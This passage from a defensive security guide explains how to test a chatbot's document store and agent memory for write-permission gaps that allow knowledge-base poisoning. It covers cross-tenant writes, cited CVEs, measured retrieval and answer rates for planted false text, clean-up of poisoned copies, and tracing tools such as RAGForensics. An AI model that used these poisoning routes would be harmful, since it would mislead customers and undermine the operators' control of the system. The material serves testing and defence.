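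In the advisory's demonstration, the collection's owner could then see and open the file. The advisory says the file could also enter the index if an owner or administrator later re-indexed the collection, but the demonstration does not include this step. The tested version was 0.9.6, and version 0.10.0 fixed the flaw.

To fix such a gap, developers should make every upload path call the same permission check before saving anything. They should also treat saving and indexing as one transaction, so that if one fails, the software undoes both. AppSec Labs cites a requirement from OWASP's verification standard that access controls fail securely even when an error occurs. The tester then repeats both attempts with new box numbers and confirms that the owner can still add pages.

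### Publishing and self-approval

A contributor may create drafts in Customer policies, so the server should accept her request to create a page, but she may not set its status to "published". The tester adds that status to an ordinary request and waits for the nightly run. A success message is fine if the page stays a draft. If the page reaches the index, developers should have the server mark every new page as a draft and let only the approval function change that status.

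To test self-approval, the tester first tries to approve a contributor's draft from that contributor's own account. The server should refuse, because contributors can't approve anything. The case is harder when the author's role includes approval. The shop's policy lets a collection owner both create and approve pages, so someone who steals an owner's account can publish a false refund period without involving anyone else.

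If the shop wants a second person to approve each page, a role check is not enough. The server has to apply two conditions:

approval allowed = (approver is a collection owner) and (approver did not write or edit this version)

This requires at least two owners for each collection, or a deputy. The tester should also have the author edit a page after someone else has approved it. If the edited text reaches the index, the approval wrongly covers the whole page instead of only the approved version. Developers can fix this by storing a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved text and having ingestion reject any page that doesn't match.

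NVISO observes that penetration testers often concentrate on technical faults such as SQL injection and overlook flaws in business logic, which take manual effort to find. Self-approval is easy to miss because the request is valid and comes from an account with the right role, so a tester has to check the approval history to see whether anyone else reviewed the text.

### Trust labels and access lists

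A contributor who changes a label can make a page visible to more people without editing its text. If the search ranks trusted pages higher, a false trust label can make the page rank above the genuine one. The tester adds the label to a request the contributor is allowed to send, such as a correction to a draft, then checks the metadata of the page and its chunks.

Servers often fail this test because they save whatever fields arrive. Wiz's *CVE-2026-41277* describes how this happened in the document store of Flowise, a drag-and-drop tool for building applications on language models. If a request to create a record contained the identifier of an existing one, the software updated that record instead, so anyone allowed to create records could also edit existing ones. Version 3.1.0 fixed it. The general fix is to list the fields each role may set and have the server refuse or ignore all others.

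Access lists can also fail because one part of the software skips a check that the rest performs. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44558* (2026) reports that when a user without the necessary permission tried to give everyone access, Open WebUI removed the grant for document collections, notes and several other kinds of content, but not for chat channels. Document collections were unaffected, but a tester who had checked only one kind of content could have missed the fault, so testers should repeat the test on each kind that feeds the index. Developers can prevent such omissions by putting the check in a single function that every part of the software must use to save access lists.

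### Connectors and re-indexing

A reader who can add a connector might be able to connect a repository that she controls and add many documents at once. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-8057* (2025) reports that in version 0.4.1 of Danswer, a tool for searching company documents, a basic user could create credentials and link them to an existing connector. Strangers could sign up for basic accounts, so requiring that role did not keep them out. The entry lists system overload as a consequence but does not mention poisoning. A tester should try creating a new connector and changing the credentials of an existing one.

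Starting an ingestion run does not itself add false text, but it lets an attacker with edit rights choose when a change is ingested. The attacker could change the refund page, start a run and restore the page a minute later, without knowing the schedule. NVD's *CVE-2026-67621* (2026) describes this kind of flaw in Flowise up to version 3.1.4. Members with view-only access to a workspace could send direct requests to trigger ingestion and refresh the vector database. They could also change the collections that applications answered from and use up paid embedding credits.

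For both operations, the server needs to check a specific permission, such as "manage connectors", before it creates anything or queues a job. The Flowise entry doesn't name a fixed version. An organisation without a known fixed version can use a server in front of the application to block ordinary users from the affected addresses until it has a tested update.

### Application keys

An application key identifies a program instead of a person. The shop's chatbot has one so it can search the index. The tester uses this key to try to insert a chunk with a new box number, then to change and delete a chunk that the administrator prepared. She has to check the results in the index itself, because changes made with the key don't appear in the wiki.

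A server can require a key without checking what that key permits. GitLab's *CVE-2026-46444* (2026) reports that Flowise's functions for managing OpenAI vector stores required a key but checked no permissions, even for changes and deletions. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-69252* (2026) describes another Flowise flaw, fixed in version 3.1.3, in which the server checked only whether the organisation had the file feature. A key issued for an unrelated purpose could therefore delete files belonging to other workspaces in the same organisation.

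The tester should try maintenance functions as well as ordinary writes. OSV's *CVE-2026-25628* (2026) describes a Qdrant flaw that let read-only accounts append to files by choosing the log file's path. A tester who only tried to insert chunks would have missed it.

If the key itself has full rights, the administrator should issue a search-only key, give it to the chatbot and cancel the old one. If the server doesn't check the key's rights, a new key won't help, and developers have to add a permission check to each operation.

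### Callers without a login

The tester repeats each request without the session identifier or any keys, then again with the identifier of a logged-out session. AppSec Labs warns that a server may make the change and then redirect the caller to a login page, so here too the tester can't rely on the reply.

Some organisations block administrative addresses at a front server and leave the application behind it unprotected. Y-Security describes a test for this in which a request is sent to a permitted address but carries a forbidden one in an extra header. The front server checks the permitted address, but some applications use the one in the header. Developers should disable that header and put the permission check in the application, where it applies however the request arrives.

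OWASP's contributors have disagreed about whether requests without a login belong in an authorization test. In *Ambiguity in the summary related to the test case* (2023), the GitHub user mojtaba13133 argued that they belong under authentication, since a caller without an account has no access level. A collaborator on the guide replied that a token can carry permissions even when nobody knows who holds it. A leaked database key fits that description, and for a document store it's safer to run these tests under either heading than to skip them.

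### Misleading results

A cached permission can make a working role check look broken. Suppose the shop creates its reader account by demoting a contributor who is still logged in. If the server stored her rights at login, she can keep writing until the session ends. The tester should log in again and repeat the request. If the server now refuses, the role check works but the server is slow to withdraw rights, which is a separate fault. AppSec Labs tests whether a downgrade takes effect on the existing session. To fix the delay, developers can have the server look up current permissions at every write, or end an account's sessions whenever its role changes.

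Group rights can cause a similar confusion. A reader's upload may succeed because she belongs to an "All staff" group that someone once allowed to edit. The cell still fails, because the policy says readers may not write, but the software is following its access list, so the fix is to remove the group's edit right. To catch this, each test account needs the same group memberships as a real employee in that role.

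The tester should also test who can change group memberships. NVD's *CVE-2026-63178* reports that in Onyx Enterprise Edition before version 4.3.0, the functions for changing groups did not check whether a curator, a role below administrator, was allowed to modify the group. A curator could therefore add accounts to a group without that permission. If the group can write to a collection, the added accounts can too. Developers should apply the check in every function that changes a group.

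An administrator's session left open in the same browser can produce a false alarm. The tester thinks she is acting as a reader, but the browser sends the administrator's identifier. The same happens if she replaces the session identifier in a recorded request but forgets to replace a second credential. Separate browser profiles for each role help, and the tester should check the wiki's log to confirm which account made the request. If it was the administrator's, the attempt did not test the reader's rights and she has to repeat it.

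A refusal can also be misleading. Many web forms contain a one-time code that the server accepts only from the session that opened the form. If the tester resends an administrator's request from a lower account with the old code, the server may reject the code without checking the role. She should get a fresh code using the lower account where she can, and confirm that the same kind of request still succeeds from the administrator's account.

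A pass is hardest to interpret when the policy itself allows too much. AppSec Labs points out that a scanner can't recognise an authorization failure because it has no model of which role should reach which function. A tester has the matrix, but it only repeats the policy, so testing against it can't show that the policy is too permissive. The shop's policy, for example, lets collection owners change metadata so that they can correct titles and dates, but it also lets them relabel an internal page as available to all customers.

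The shop can find such rules by comparing each allowed cell with several months of logs. If owners have corrected many titles but never changed a page's audience, the shop can make these separate operations and require a second person for audience changes. It should change the written policy first, then the matrix and the settings, so that the next test checks for the new refusal.

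## Horizontal tests for writing into another's documents

A horizontal test targets a document that belongs to another user, rather than lowering the caller's rank as a vertical test does. For example, account A, a contributor on the support team, tries an operation on a page that belongs to account B, a contributor in the repair workshop. Both are allowed to edit pages, so a server that checks only for the contributor role will let A through.

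The audio shop's full matrix has 42 horizontal cells, 14 for each of its three groups. In 28 of them, one business tries to write into the other's documents. The remaining 14 test writes between the support team and the workshop.

The method follows the numbered steps of WSTG-ATHZ-02, with a marker added:

1. From B's account, create a page about a new box and note the page's identifier.
2. From A's account, edit one of A's own pages and record the request in the proxy. This confirms that the request works.
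3. Replace the page identifier with B's, change the weight and send the request in A's session.
4. Check the source, the index and retrieval. Ask the chatbot from B's side, since B's colleagues and customers are the people who would get the false answer.

The tester then swaps the accounts and repeats the attempt. She should also run the test with the two collection owners' accounts, because an owner's forbidden edit needs no approval and can reach the index that night, while a contributor's may wait as a draft in the workshop's approval queue.

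A server may refuse with a 404 ("not found") instead of a 403, so that A doesn't learn that the page exists. The tester can check whether this works by requesting an identifier that belongs to nobody and comparing the replies. If they differ, A can find out which pages exist, which is a small information leak but doesn't let A write to them.

### Five ways to write across a boundary

| What A attempts | Expected result | Sign of failure | Usual cause | Repair |
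|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit B's page by its identifier | 403 or 404 | A's text appears in B's page or in a draft of it | The server checks A's role but not who owns the page | Look up the page's collection and check A's rights there |
| Add or move a page to B's collection | 403 | A's page appears in the collection | The server doesn't check A's rights at the destination | Check both the page and the destination |
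| Name B's tenant in the request | The server refuses or ignores the field | A's text carries B's tenant label | The server trusts the field | Take the tenant from the login |
| Reuse B's document identifier | A refusal, or two separate documents | B's marker disappears from the index | Identifiers are unique within a tenant but not across the index | Have the server create identifiers that are unique across the index |
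| Write to B's agent session or memory | 403, and no new entry | B's agent repeats A's marker | The store uses the session identifier alone | Store entries by tenant, user and session, and check all three on every request |

The tester should try moving an existing page into another team's collection as well as creating a new one there, because moves are easy to overlook. A support owner is allowed to edit her own approved page, so the server might let her change its collection to the workshop's "Repair guides". If the page keeps its approved status, it skips the workshop's review.

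A trusted tenant field is dangerous because if A labels a page as the partner's, the read filter shows it to the partner's customers and hides it from the shop's. A tester who searched only from A's account would find nothing and might record a pass. Thornton (2026), in *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG*, says a defence works only if the system, not the uploader, assigns tenant labels. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, likewise assume that ingestion sets a document's owner and that nobody can change it afterwards. A horizontal write test checks whether that assumption is true.

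Reused identifiers cause trouble because many vector databases insert and replace chunks with the same operation, often called an upsert, which replaces the old chunk if the identifier already exists. Suppose ingestion builds identifiers from the file name and chunk number, and both shops have a file called "returns". When the audio shop uploads its file, its chunk "returns-1" replaces the partner's chunk with the same identifier.

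If the new chunk carries the audio shop's label, the partner's chatbot loses its refund rule. If the database keeps the old label, the partner's customers get the audio shop's rule. Two employees could cause either problem by accident. The partner's wiki page is still correct in both cases, but the nightly run won't repair the index because the connector fetches only pages that have changed.

To test for it, the tester uploads a file with the same name from each account, each about a different box. The next morning, she checks that both numbers are in the index. She then sends a request from A that explicitly includes B's identifier. Adding the tenant's name to the identifier helps only if different combinations of tenant and file names can't produce the same result. If a colon joins the names, tenant "a:b" with file "c" and tenant "a" with file "b:c" both give "a:b:c".

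Agent memory needs the same test because people can write to it through a conversation. Xu and colleagues list three attacks, AgentPoison, MemoryGraft and MINJA, that plant records in an agent's memory to affect what it later retrieves, plans or does. The tester starts a session as A, replaces the session identifier with B's, asks the agent to remember a box's weight, and then asks about the box from B's account. AppSec Labs also recommends testing simultaneous sessions, sessions resumed after a gap, and one user on two devices.

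Aitherium's *The Silent Data Leak in Multi-Tenant AI*, a developer's review of its own software, describes two relevant faults. One component stored an agent's reasoning records by session identifier alone, so two tenants that generated the same identifier would share records. Another passed the tenant's name to the memory search as a hint, and a search that did not apply the hint would return the nearest entries from all tenants. Aitherium was concerned about leaks, but one tenant can also mislead another if its entries appear in the other's search results.

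### Keeping tenants apart

A company that serves several tenants can give each one its own index, split one index into namespaces (named partitions that the system searches separately), or store all chunks together and filter them by tenant label.

| Design | Mistake that defeats it | How to test for the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Separate indexes | The application lets the request choose the index, or one key opens them all | Use A's session or key on B's index |
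| Separate namespaces | The application takes the namespace from the request, or uses a shared default when it is missing | Send B's namespace, then send none |
| Metadata filter | One search path omits the filter, or a chunk has a wrong or missing label | Try every search path, and look for unlabelled chunks |

*Per-Tenant Inference Isolation* (2026), a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, says a shared index with a filter is cheap and spreads the load well across millions of small tenants. It counts both namespaces and separate indexes as physical separation. Another post on the same blog, *Cross-Tenant Data Leakage in Shared LLM Infrastructure* (2026), calls Pinecone's namespaces an organisational boundary. Both descriptions are reasonable, because namespaces keep the chunks in separate groups but give little protection if the same key can open every namespace and the application picks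 the wrong one.

These designs all depend on correct information about the caller. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) notes that filters, separate indexes and outside gateways need authorization data at retrieval time. Some newer schemes build the policy into the embeddings instead, for example by rotating each policy's embeddings differently, so that a question matches only documents under the same policy.

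Tenants can share language models even when their documents are kept separate. Arceo and Narsing share the models and control which documents go into each prompt. They point out that giving each of N tenants its own copy of M models requires N × M installations, while sharing the models requires M. With 50 tenants and three models, sharing reduces the number of installations from 150 to three.

The choice of design matters most for poisoning when someone steals a write key. In a mixed index, a stolen key that can write any label lets the thief poison every tenant. Separate indexes contain the damage if each has its own write key. The audio shop has only two tenants, so it can easily maintain separate indexes and keys. Its support team and workshop can share an index with a filter, since the same company is responsible for both.

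### Testing reading with the same accounts

The tester should use the same accounts to try reading across each boundary, because a gap in read restrictions can let an attacker poison another chatbot's answers without a forbidden write. If the partner's chatbot also retrieves the audio shop's pages, a support employee can expose the partner's customers to a false refund period by editing a page she is allowed to edit. All 42 horizontal write cells could pass even with this route open.

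AppSec Labs' procedure uses two accounts with access to different documents. The tester asks one account questions whose answers exist only in the other's documents, varying the wording to test the search rather than one exact phrase. Signs of failure include a leaked answer, a citation to a document the user can't open, and a refusal that names the hidden source. AppSec Labs regards a system as having no access control if it retrieves everything and only instructs the model not to reveal restricted content.

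To find the cause of a leak, the tester looks up the leaked chunk in the index. If its tenant label or access list is missing or wrong, the fault occurred during ingestion. If the label or list is correct, the search didn't enforce it. tianpan.co (2026) describes this second fault as common, with the system checking whether a user may upload a document but never who may retrieve it. The repair depends on which fault occurred, because a better search filter can't restore labels missing from the index.

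A self-published demonstration shows three ways a search can leak. In *Day 15｜Microsoft Foundry 的 AI Agent 攻防實戰*, the pseudonymous developer 大魔術熊貓工程師 (2026) invented two tenants, bamboo-hq and moon-rabbit-lab, and wrote vulnerable and repaired versions of a small search program. All the documents are synthetic, and the program runs locally without a real Azure index. Alice, who works for bamboo-hq, tries to get moon-rabbit-lab's private purchasing rules.

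- **A trusted field.** The request asks for documents from all tenants, and the vulnerable search complies. The repaired version builds the filter on the server from Alice's identity.
- **A shared cache.** Mallory, from the other tenant, searches for the rules, and the program saves the result under the question alone. When Alice asks the same question, she gets Mallory's result without the search filter ever running. The repair saves results by tenant, user and question, and checks permission again each time it reuses one.
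- **Lookup by identifier.** Alice supplies the document's identifier and the program returns it without a search. The repair compares the document's tenant with hers.

The repaired program blocked the foreign document and still gave Alice her own company's expense policy. Correcting the search filter fixed neither the cache nor the lookup, so a tester has to try each path separately. The demonstration doesn't measure how often real products have these faults. The developer also notes that identifiers leak through citations, browser histories, logs and caches, so even an identifier that is hard to guess can't replace a permission check. Someone trying to edit another team's page could collect its identifier in the same way.

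### Permissions that arrive late

An access list that was correct when the index copied it can still cause a leak once it is out of date. Suppose the workshop closes a page to the support team at noon, but the index only copies permissions at midnight. Support staff can still retrieve the page's chunks for twelve hours. If the connector fetches only pages whose text has changed, it may never copy the new access list.

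The tester can measure this delay with a marker page that both teams may read. She removes one team's access, confirms that the wiki denies that team the page, and repeats a question about it from that team's account until the page's chunk stops appearing. If the chunk still appears after the next run, the process isn't copying permission changes at all. She should also remove someone from a group, because this changes what the person may read without altering any page's access list.

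The shop can shorten the delay by having the wiki send permission changes as they happen. For sensitive collections, the search can also check each selected chunk's permissions in the wiki before passing it to the model, which adds some time to each question.

### Filtering before or after the search

A system can restrict the search to permitted chunks, or search everything and then remove what the user may not read. Arceo and Narsing express the required result as a set:

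{ d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit }

Here D is the whole collection, q the question, u the user, θ the minimum relevance and P the access policy. Without a separate permission check, a system will return another tenant's document whenever it matches best. In their tests, searches without this check leaked another tenant's data in 98–100% of attempts, and adding it stopped the leaks.

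Filtering afterwards can meet the same security requirement, but it may leave the model with too little to read. Suppose the audio shop owns 10% of the chunks in a shared index, the system retrieves the top ten, and relevance is unrelated to ownership. On average, only one of the ten belongs to the shop. The chance that none does is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

so about a third of questions would get no usable passage. In practice a question about the shop's own products would do better than this. But another tenant could make things worse deliberately, by writing ten pages that match a common question more closely than the shop's own page. The filter would remove all ten and the chatbot would have nothing left to answer from, even though no false text had reached it.

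Arceo and Narsing therefore recommend databases that apply the filter during the search, such as Qdrant, Milvus and pgvector. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of 26 studies on access restrictions in RAG, also concludes that late checks are far riskier than early ones. A fixed filter compares labels, so it gives the same result every time. *ARBITER* (2025) instead uses AI to decide which requests a role permits and reports 85% accuracy, but roughly one wrong decision in seven is too many for a tenant boundary.

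Chen, Tackman and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Access Control with Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe AC-RAG, an early research prototype that filters results after retrieval. It searched all 40 synthetic patient profiles in a Chroma store, checked the results against permissions kept in a separate database, and gave the model only what the user was allowed to see. In one example, a restricted user asked about two patients and got the symptoms of one, along with advice to ask "User1" about the other. An attacker could also learn from that advice which account to steal.

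AC-RAG shows that the design can work, but Chen and colleagues did not report its leakage rate or how much delay it adds. Its average answer relevance was 0.98, compared with 0.96 for a version that gave the model all 40 profiles at once. This comparison measures the benefit of retrieval, not the effect of the permission check.

In a follow-up, *Metadata-aware RAG for Enforcing Access Control and Metadata-based Filtering*, Chen and Taipalus (2026) moved the filter into the search and used 16,412 medical questions and answers. On 500 test questions, the precision of the retrieved text rose from 0.89 to 0.95 and answer correctness from 0.49 to 0.56. The filter also narrowed the search to the question's category, such as symptoms or treatment, which probably explains much of the gain.

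This study gives no leakage rate either, and one of its examples contradicts its policy. The policy lets only doctors see symptoms, but the system answered a patient's question about them and recorded the access as allowed. Filling in a matrix beforehand would have revealed this. Both prototypes distinguish users by role or access level, so neither tests a boundary between users with the same privileges.

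### Leaks through shared names

Thornton's Retrieval Pivot study does test boundaries between tenants and departments, and measures leakage and cost. It concerns systems that add a knowledge graph to ordinary search. The graph links each chunk to the people, companies and products it mentions. After the search selects some chunks, the system follows these links to find related ones.

The leak takes two steps. Suppose a support page and a confidential partner page both mention the same courier. When a support employee asks a question, the search correctly retrieves the support page. The system then follows a link from that page to the courier's name, follows another from the name to the partner page, and adds the partner page to the prompt. This happens because the system applies the tenant filter to the search but not to the graph links.

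| Collection | Groups kept apart | Questions with a leak | Leaked items per question | Questions with a leak after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 synthetic business documents | 4 tenants | 95% | 16.0 | 0% |
| 50,000 Enron emails | 5 departments | 70% | 7.1 | 0% |
| 887 sections of US company filings | 4 industries | 9% | 0.4 | 0% |

These were ordinary questions, with no planted documents. An ordinary search with a tenant filter leaked nothing on any of the three collections. Thornton also planted 9 to 20 chunks to create more links, and every attack question then leaked. But the graph was already so open that more elaborate attacks extracted no more than simple ones.

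The repair checks the tenant and sensitivity label of every item the system reaches through the graph. It added no measurable delay, with a median time per question of 26.7 milliseconds without the check and 26.5 with it. But on the synthetic documents, the number of permitted items per question fell from 94 to 56, a loss of 40%. Shared names belong to no tenant, so they fail the check and disappear along with the links through them. Thornton concedes that this amounts to switching off links through names, and suggests recording which tenants mention each name as a finer solution for later work.

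A correctly written check should produce the zeros in the last column, because the study counts an item as leaked if its label doesn't match the user's, and the repair removes items on the same basis. The result does show that one check in the right place is enough when the labels are right. Thornton tested wrong labels by randomly altering up to 5% of the sensitivity labels, but didn't alter the tenant labels.

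Forged tenant labels are the more serious threat for poisoning. In Thornton's forgery test, planted documents carried the target tenant's name, and the check still prevented leaks. But the test measured what the attacker's side could read, not whether the target's own users would retrieve the forged documents. A check that compares labels would treat those documents as the target's. Testing for this requires writing a document with the target's name in the tenant field, then asking a question from the target's account.

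For a store with a knowledge graph, the tester should put the same invented name in A's and B's marker pages, such as a supplier that appears nowhere else. She then logs in to each account, asks about that account's own box, and checks the retrieval trace for the other account's page, because the models in Thornton's tests often left leaked names out of their answers.

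## Judging how serious a gap is and removing what came through it

In the vertical tests, a reader uploaded a marker document that reached Customer policies and then appeared in an answer. This proves that the gap exists, but it doesn't show how much harm an attacker could do with it, because the marker was about the weight of an invented box, which no customer asks about. To measure the potential harm, the tester needs a marker on a subject that customers do ask about.

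Suppose the genuine returns page on the test copy tells customers to fill in form R-12. The tester uses the gap to add another page about headphone returns, which gives the form as KR-7061. She then measures three rates:

1. **Entering the index.** She makes ten uploads, each with its own form number, and looks them up after the nightly run. All ten are there. She removes nine before going on.
2. **Retrieval by other people.** From a customer's account, she asks 30 questions about returns, picked at random from the chatbot's log. The marker appears in 12 of the retrieval traces.
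3. **Changing the answer.** In 3 of those 12 cases, the chatbot tells the customer to use form KR-7061.

The chance that a question about returns gets the false form number is the product of the three:

10/10 × 12/30 × 3/12 = 0.10

The shop should record all three rates because they have different causes and change at different times. The first depends on permission checks, the second on search settings and competing pages, and the third on the model. In Eric's fifteen-run experiment, the malicious document reached the model once the search returned two passages instead of one.

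The gap therefore stays open even if the current model ignores the marker. If the shop switches to a model that follows the marker in 90% of cases instead of 25%, the overall rate rises from 10% to 36% with no change in permissions. An attacker's text can also be more persuasive than the marker, for example by calling the genuine rule outdated.

The tester should read the answers herself rather than rely on a text search, which would flag a reply even if the chatbot mentioned form KR-7061 only to warn that two pages disagree. The opposite error also happens. Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) found that the scoring program in *AfterDeleteBench*, a test of what AI agents still reveal after a deletion, could record a failure when the reply contained the secret in the wrong format.

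### What no retrievals in 30 questions can prove

If none of the 30 questions had retrieved the marker, the true rate could still be well above zero. Let p be the share of all such questions that would retrieve it. The chance that 30 independent questions all miss is (1 − p)³⁰. The highest rate compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

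The tester can therefore rule out rates above about 10%, but not lower ones. If customers ask 2,000 questions about returns each month, a 9.5% rate would expose 190 of them to the false page.

| Independent tries, none successful | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The first row applies to the five runs in which Eric's model received the attack text and ignored it. A model that obeys the same text almost half the time could also produce that result.

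The calculation assumes that the questions are independent. Thirty rewordings of one question have similar embeddings, so they tend to hit or miss together and provide little more information than one question. The tester can avoid this by choosing questions at random from the log and dropping near-duplicates from the same conversation.

### Ranking three findings

Suppose the tests confirm three gaps at the shop. One involves the agent that saves summaries of support tickets and can now also approve small refunds. The workshop has its own assistant, which can order spare parts.

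| Finding | Who can write | Who can retrieve the text | What the system can do with it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent saves customers' claims in shared memory | Anyone with an email address | All customers | Answer questions, approve refunds up to $200 | Until somebody finds it |
| A reader's upload enters Customer policies | 25 support employees | All customers | Answer questions | Until somebody finds it |
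| Support's collection owners can edit Repair guides | 2 people | 12 technicians | Answer questions, order parts up to $50 | Up to a month, when the workshop reviews its guides |

The agent's memory comes first. It is at least as bad as the other two in every column, so the shop doesn't have to decide which column matters most.

The other two are harder to rank. More people can exploit the upload gap, and false text there would reach far more readers, but the repair assistant can spend money. The shop ranks the upload gap second because a false refund period could mislead thousands of customers, while a wrong order costs at most $50. It would reverse this ranking if the guides covered lithium batteries, because a false charging voltage could start a fire. Scoring each column from 1 to 5 and multiplying the scores would not show this reasoning.

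Findings that are otherwise about equally serious can be ranked by their measured retrieval rate. A low answer rate is a poor reason to rank a finding lower, because that rate may change with the next model.

### Copies that survive deletion

Closing a gap stops new false text but leaves the old text in place, and copies of that text can outlast the source page. Eric (2026) tested this with an invented refund policy in a self-published experiment, *資料投毒與知識庫污染*. The approved version gave customers 30 days. An outside editor then published an unreviewed version that gave them 180 days, and the ingestion process copied it. Eric revoked that version and later rebuilt the searchable copy. The experiment included five runs in each of four states.

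| State | 180-day version valid at the source | Runs with it in the searchable copy | Runs in which the model received it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | No | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Poisoned | Yes | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Revoked, copy not rebuilt | No | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Revoked and rebuilt | No | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

In the third state, an administrator who checked only the source would have thought the problem was solved. The experiment is very small and used neither embeddings nor a vector database. Its search gives the same result every time, so only the model's output could vary across the five runs in each state. The experiment shows how the failure happens but can't measure how often it happens in real products. Eric points out that a failed rebuild, a blocked queue or a long-lived cache can cause the same fault without any attacker.

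Summaries are harder to clean up than chunks because a model has reworded the original. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, planted random codes in chat histories and had a memory system summarise them. When they deleted only the original messages, questions still recovered the codes from the summaries in about 20% of cases, roughly the same as with no deletion. Three methods each reduced recovery to zero: rewriting the summaries from cleaned messages, removing the codes from every copy, and replacing the codes with a redaction mark. The deletion test used only 50 histories, so by the formula above the true recovery rate could still be as high as about 6%.

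Saleh and colleagues found a higher rate. They compared an agent that had seen a secret and then lost the original record with one that had never seen the secret. A single question recovered the secret from the first agent in about two-thirds of cases and never from the second. The rates probably differ because Saleh and colleagues' summaries copied messages word for word, while Chen and colleagues' summaries usually dropped the random codes. A summary is more likely to keep a refund period than a random code because the refund period is useful information.

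Searching the store for the exact false sentence can therefore miss copies. In another of Saleh and colleagues' tests, only the separate parts of a secret and a public rule for joining them remained. Three small models still reconstructed the secret in 62% to 99% of cases. Removing or rebuilding every summary linked to the deleted record reduced recovery to zero, but the benchmark had a complete record of which summaries came from which messages, and many companies won't have one.

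The number of copies can be large. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) reports that in one run a model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 conversation turns, and that a new summary can repeat a detail from an older one. It also found that version 2.2.1 of mem0, a memory tool for agents, writes the text of a deleted memory into a history table. This is a privacy problem, but it affects answers only if a search reads that table. Backups matter more for poisoning, because restoring one can bring the false text back.

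Some memory systems "forget" old entries by ranking them lower instead of deleting them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, points out that the right question can still retrieve such an entry. This method is therefore unsuitable for removing a false refund policy.

### Removing the text and rebuilding

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives four steps for removing a stored fact: identify everything derived from it, invalidate those copies, clear them from caches, and rebuild the rest from authorised sources. For a poisoned document store, the shop also has to close the gap first and save evidence. The whole procedure is:

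1. Close the gap and test it again with a new marker. Otherwise the attacker can put the text back.
2. Save a read-only copy of the index, the agent's memory, the page histories and the logs. Investigators will need the false text after the clean-up.
3. Find the copies. Look up chunks by the source document's identifier, then search for the false claim in several wordings. Include cached answers, summaries and memories.
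4. Exclude these copies from search immediately, since a full rebuild may take hours.
5. Delete the false source text, clear the caches and rebuild the index from approved pages. Switch the chatbot to the new index only when it is complete.
6. Repeat the questions that retrieved the false text and check the traces. Label old backups so that nobody restores them without cleaning them first.

The fifth step is different for the agent's memory because its sources are conversations, not wiki pages. If each memory records the ticket it came from, the shop can delete the affected memories and summarise the remaining tickets again. Otherwise, the safest choice is to delete every memory written since the gap opened, even though this also loses accurate notes.

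Existing copies of the false sentence still need to be removed, even if a filter blocks it from being saved again. Saleh and colleagues tested a filter that compared each new memory with a deleted secret. It blocked exact repeats but left existing copies in place, and by design it ignored paraphrases.

The sixth step needs its own score. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that a system can complete its task while a deleted fact still influences the answer. For example, the chatbot might answer 99% of customers correctly but still give the old false period to someone who words the question differently.

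### Looking for earlier abuse

Someone else may have found a gap before the tester did, so the shop first works out when it opened, for instance from the release date of the faulty upload function or the log entry for a permission change. It then lists every write between that date and the repair and checks each one against the permission matrix. Any write not allowed under the matrix needs an explanation. For the upload gap, that means every file in Customer policies that came from a reader's account.

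Some of these writes will be innocent. An employee may have chosen the wrong folder, or an old script may have relied on the excess permission. The investigator therefore compares the text before and after each write and asks the collection owner about any change to a price, a deadline, a payment address or a link.

The investigator also needs the page histories, to find edits that somebody quickly reversed, and the ingestion log's timestamps, to see which of those edits reached the index. The investigator then compares the saved index with the source. A chunk that matches no version of any page suggests a direct write to the database, although an ingestion fault could also produce one.

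OWASP recommends recording every change to an agent's memory in a log that can be added to but not edited. Investigators can use the log to reconstruct what the memory contained at an earlier time. The shop can then use retrieval traces to find and contact the users whose questions returned the false text.

A clean log can rule out abuse only for the period it covers. If the gap was open for two years and the shop keeps logs for 90 days, the log can't show whether anyone used the gap before then. Writes from an owner's stolen account also match the matrix, so the investigator has to look for other signs, such as an unfamiliar address or an edit the owner doesn't remember. If the log doesn't cover the whole period, the shop should compare the current pages with an older backup or ask the owners to review them.

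### Tracing a bad answer to its source

Sometimes the first sign of poisoning is a customer's complaint about a wrong answer. If the system kept the retrieval trace, an investigator can start with the few passages the model received. Researchers have built two tools for finding the responsible passages, including those that ranked just too low to appear in the trace.

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGForensics, which takes the question and the wrong answer and retrieves the top K passages. A language model then judges whether each passage pushes toward that answer, true or not. RAGForensics sets aside the flagged passages and searches again until it has K unflagged passages.

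The researchers tested three attacks on each of three question sets, with 50 wrong answers per combination. RAGForensics classified 97.4% to 99.6% of passages correctly. Its accuracy was still at least 96.4% when attackers added the right answer to their text or claimed that the text supported it.

Much of the same team then built RAGOrigin, which Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, tested on 15 attacks and seven datasets. It ranks passages by similarity to the question, divides them into groups of K and has the model answer from each group. It stops when half the groups no longer produce the wrong answer, which usually leaves a few dozen passages to examine. Each passage u then gets a score:

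score(u) = (E + Q + A) / 3

E is the similarity between the embeddings of the passage and the question. Q measures how well a language model can predict the question from the passage, and A measures how well it can predict the wrong answer from the passage and the question. RAGOrigin puts the three on a common scale and averages them. It then uses a clustering program to split the passages into two groups by score, and treats the higher-scoring group as poisoned.

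The second study compared the tools on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Some of its attacks planted a specific answer, while others made the system refuse to answer.

| Result | RAGForensics | RAGOrigin |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned passages missed, specific-answer attacks | 0–1% | 0% |
| Poisoned passages missed, refusal attacks | 54–87% | 0% |
| Genuine passages wrongly flagged | 0–6% | 0–3% |
| Refusal attacks that still worked after removal | 56–93% | 0% |

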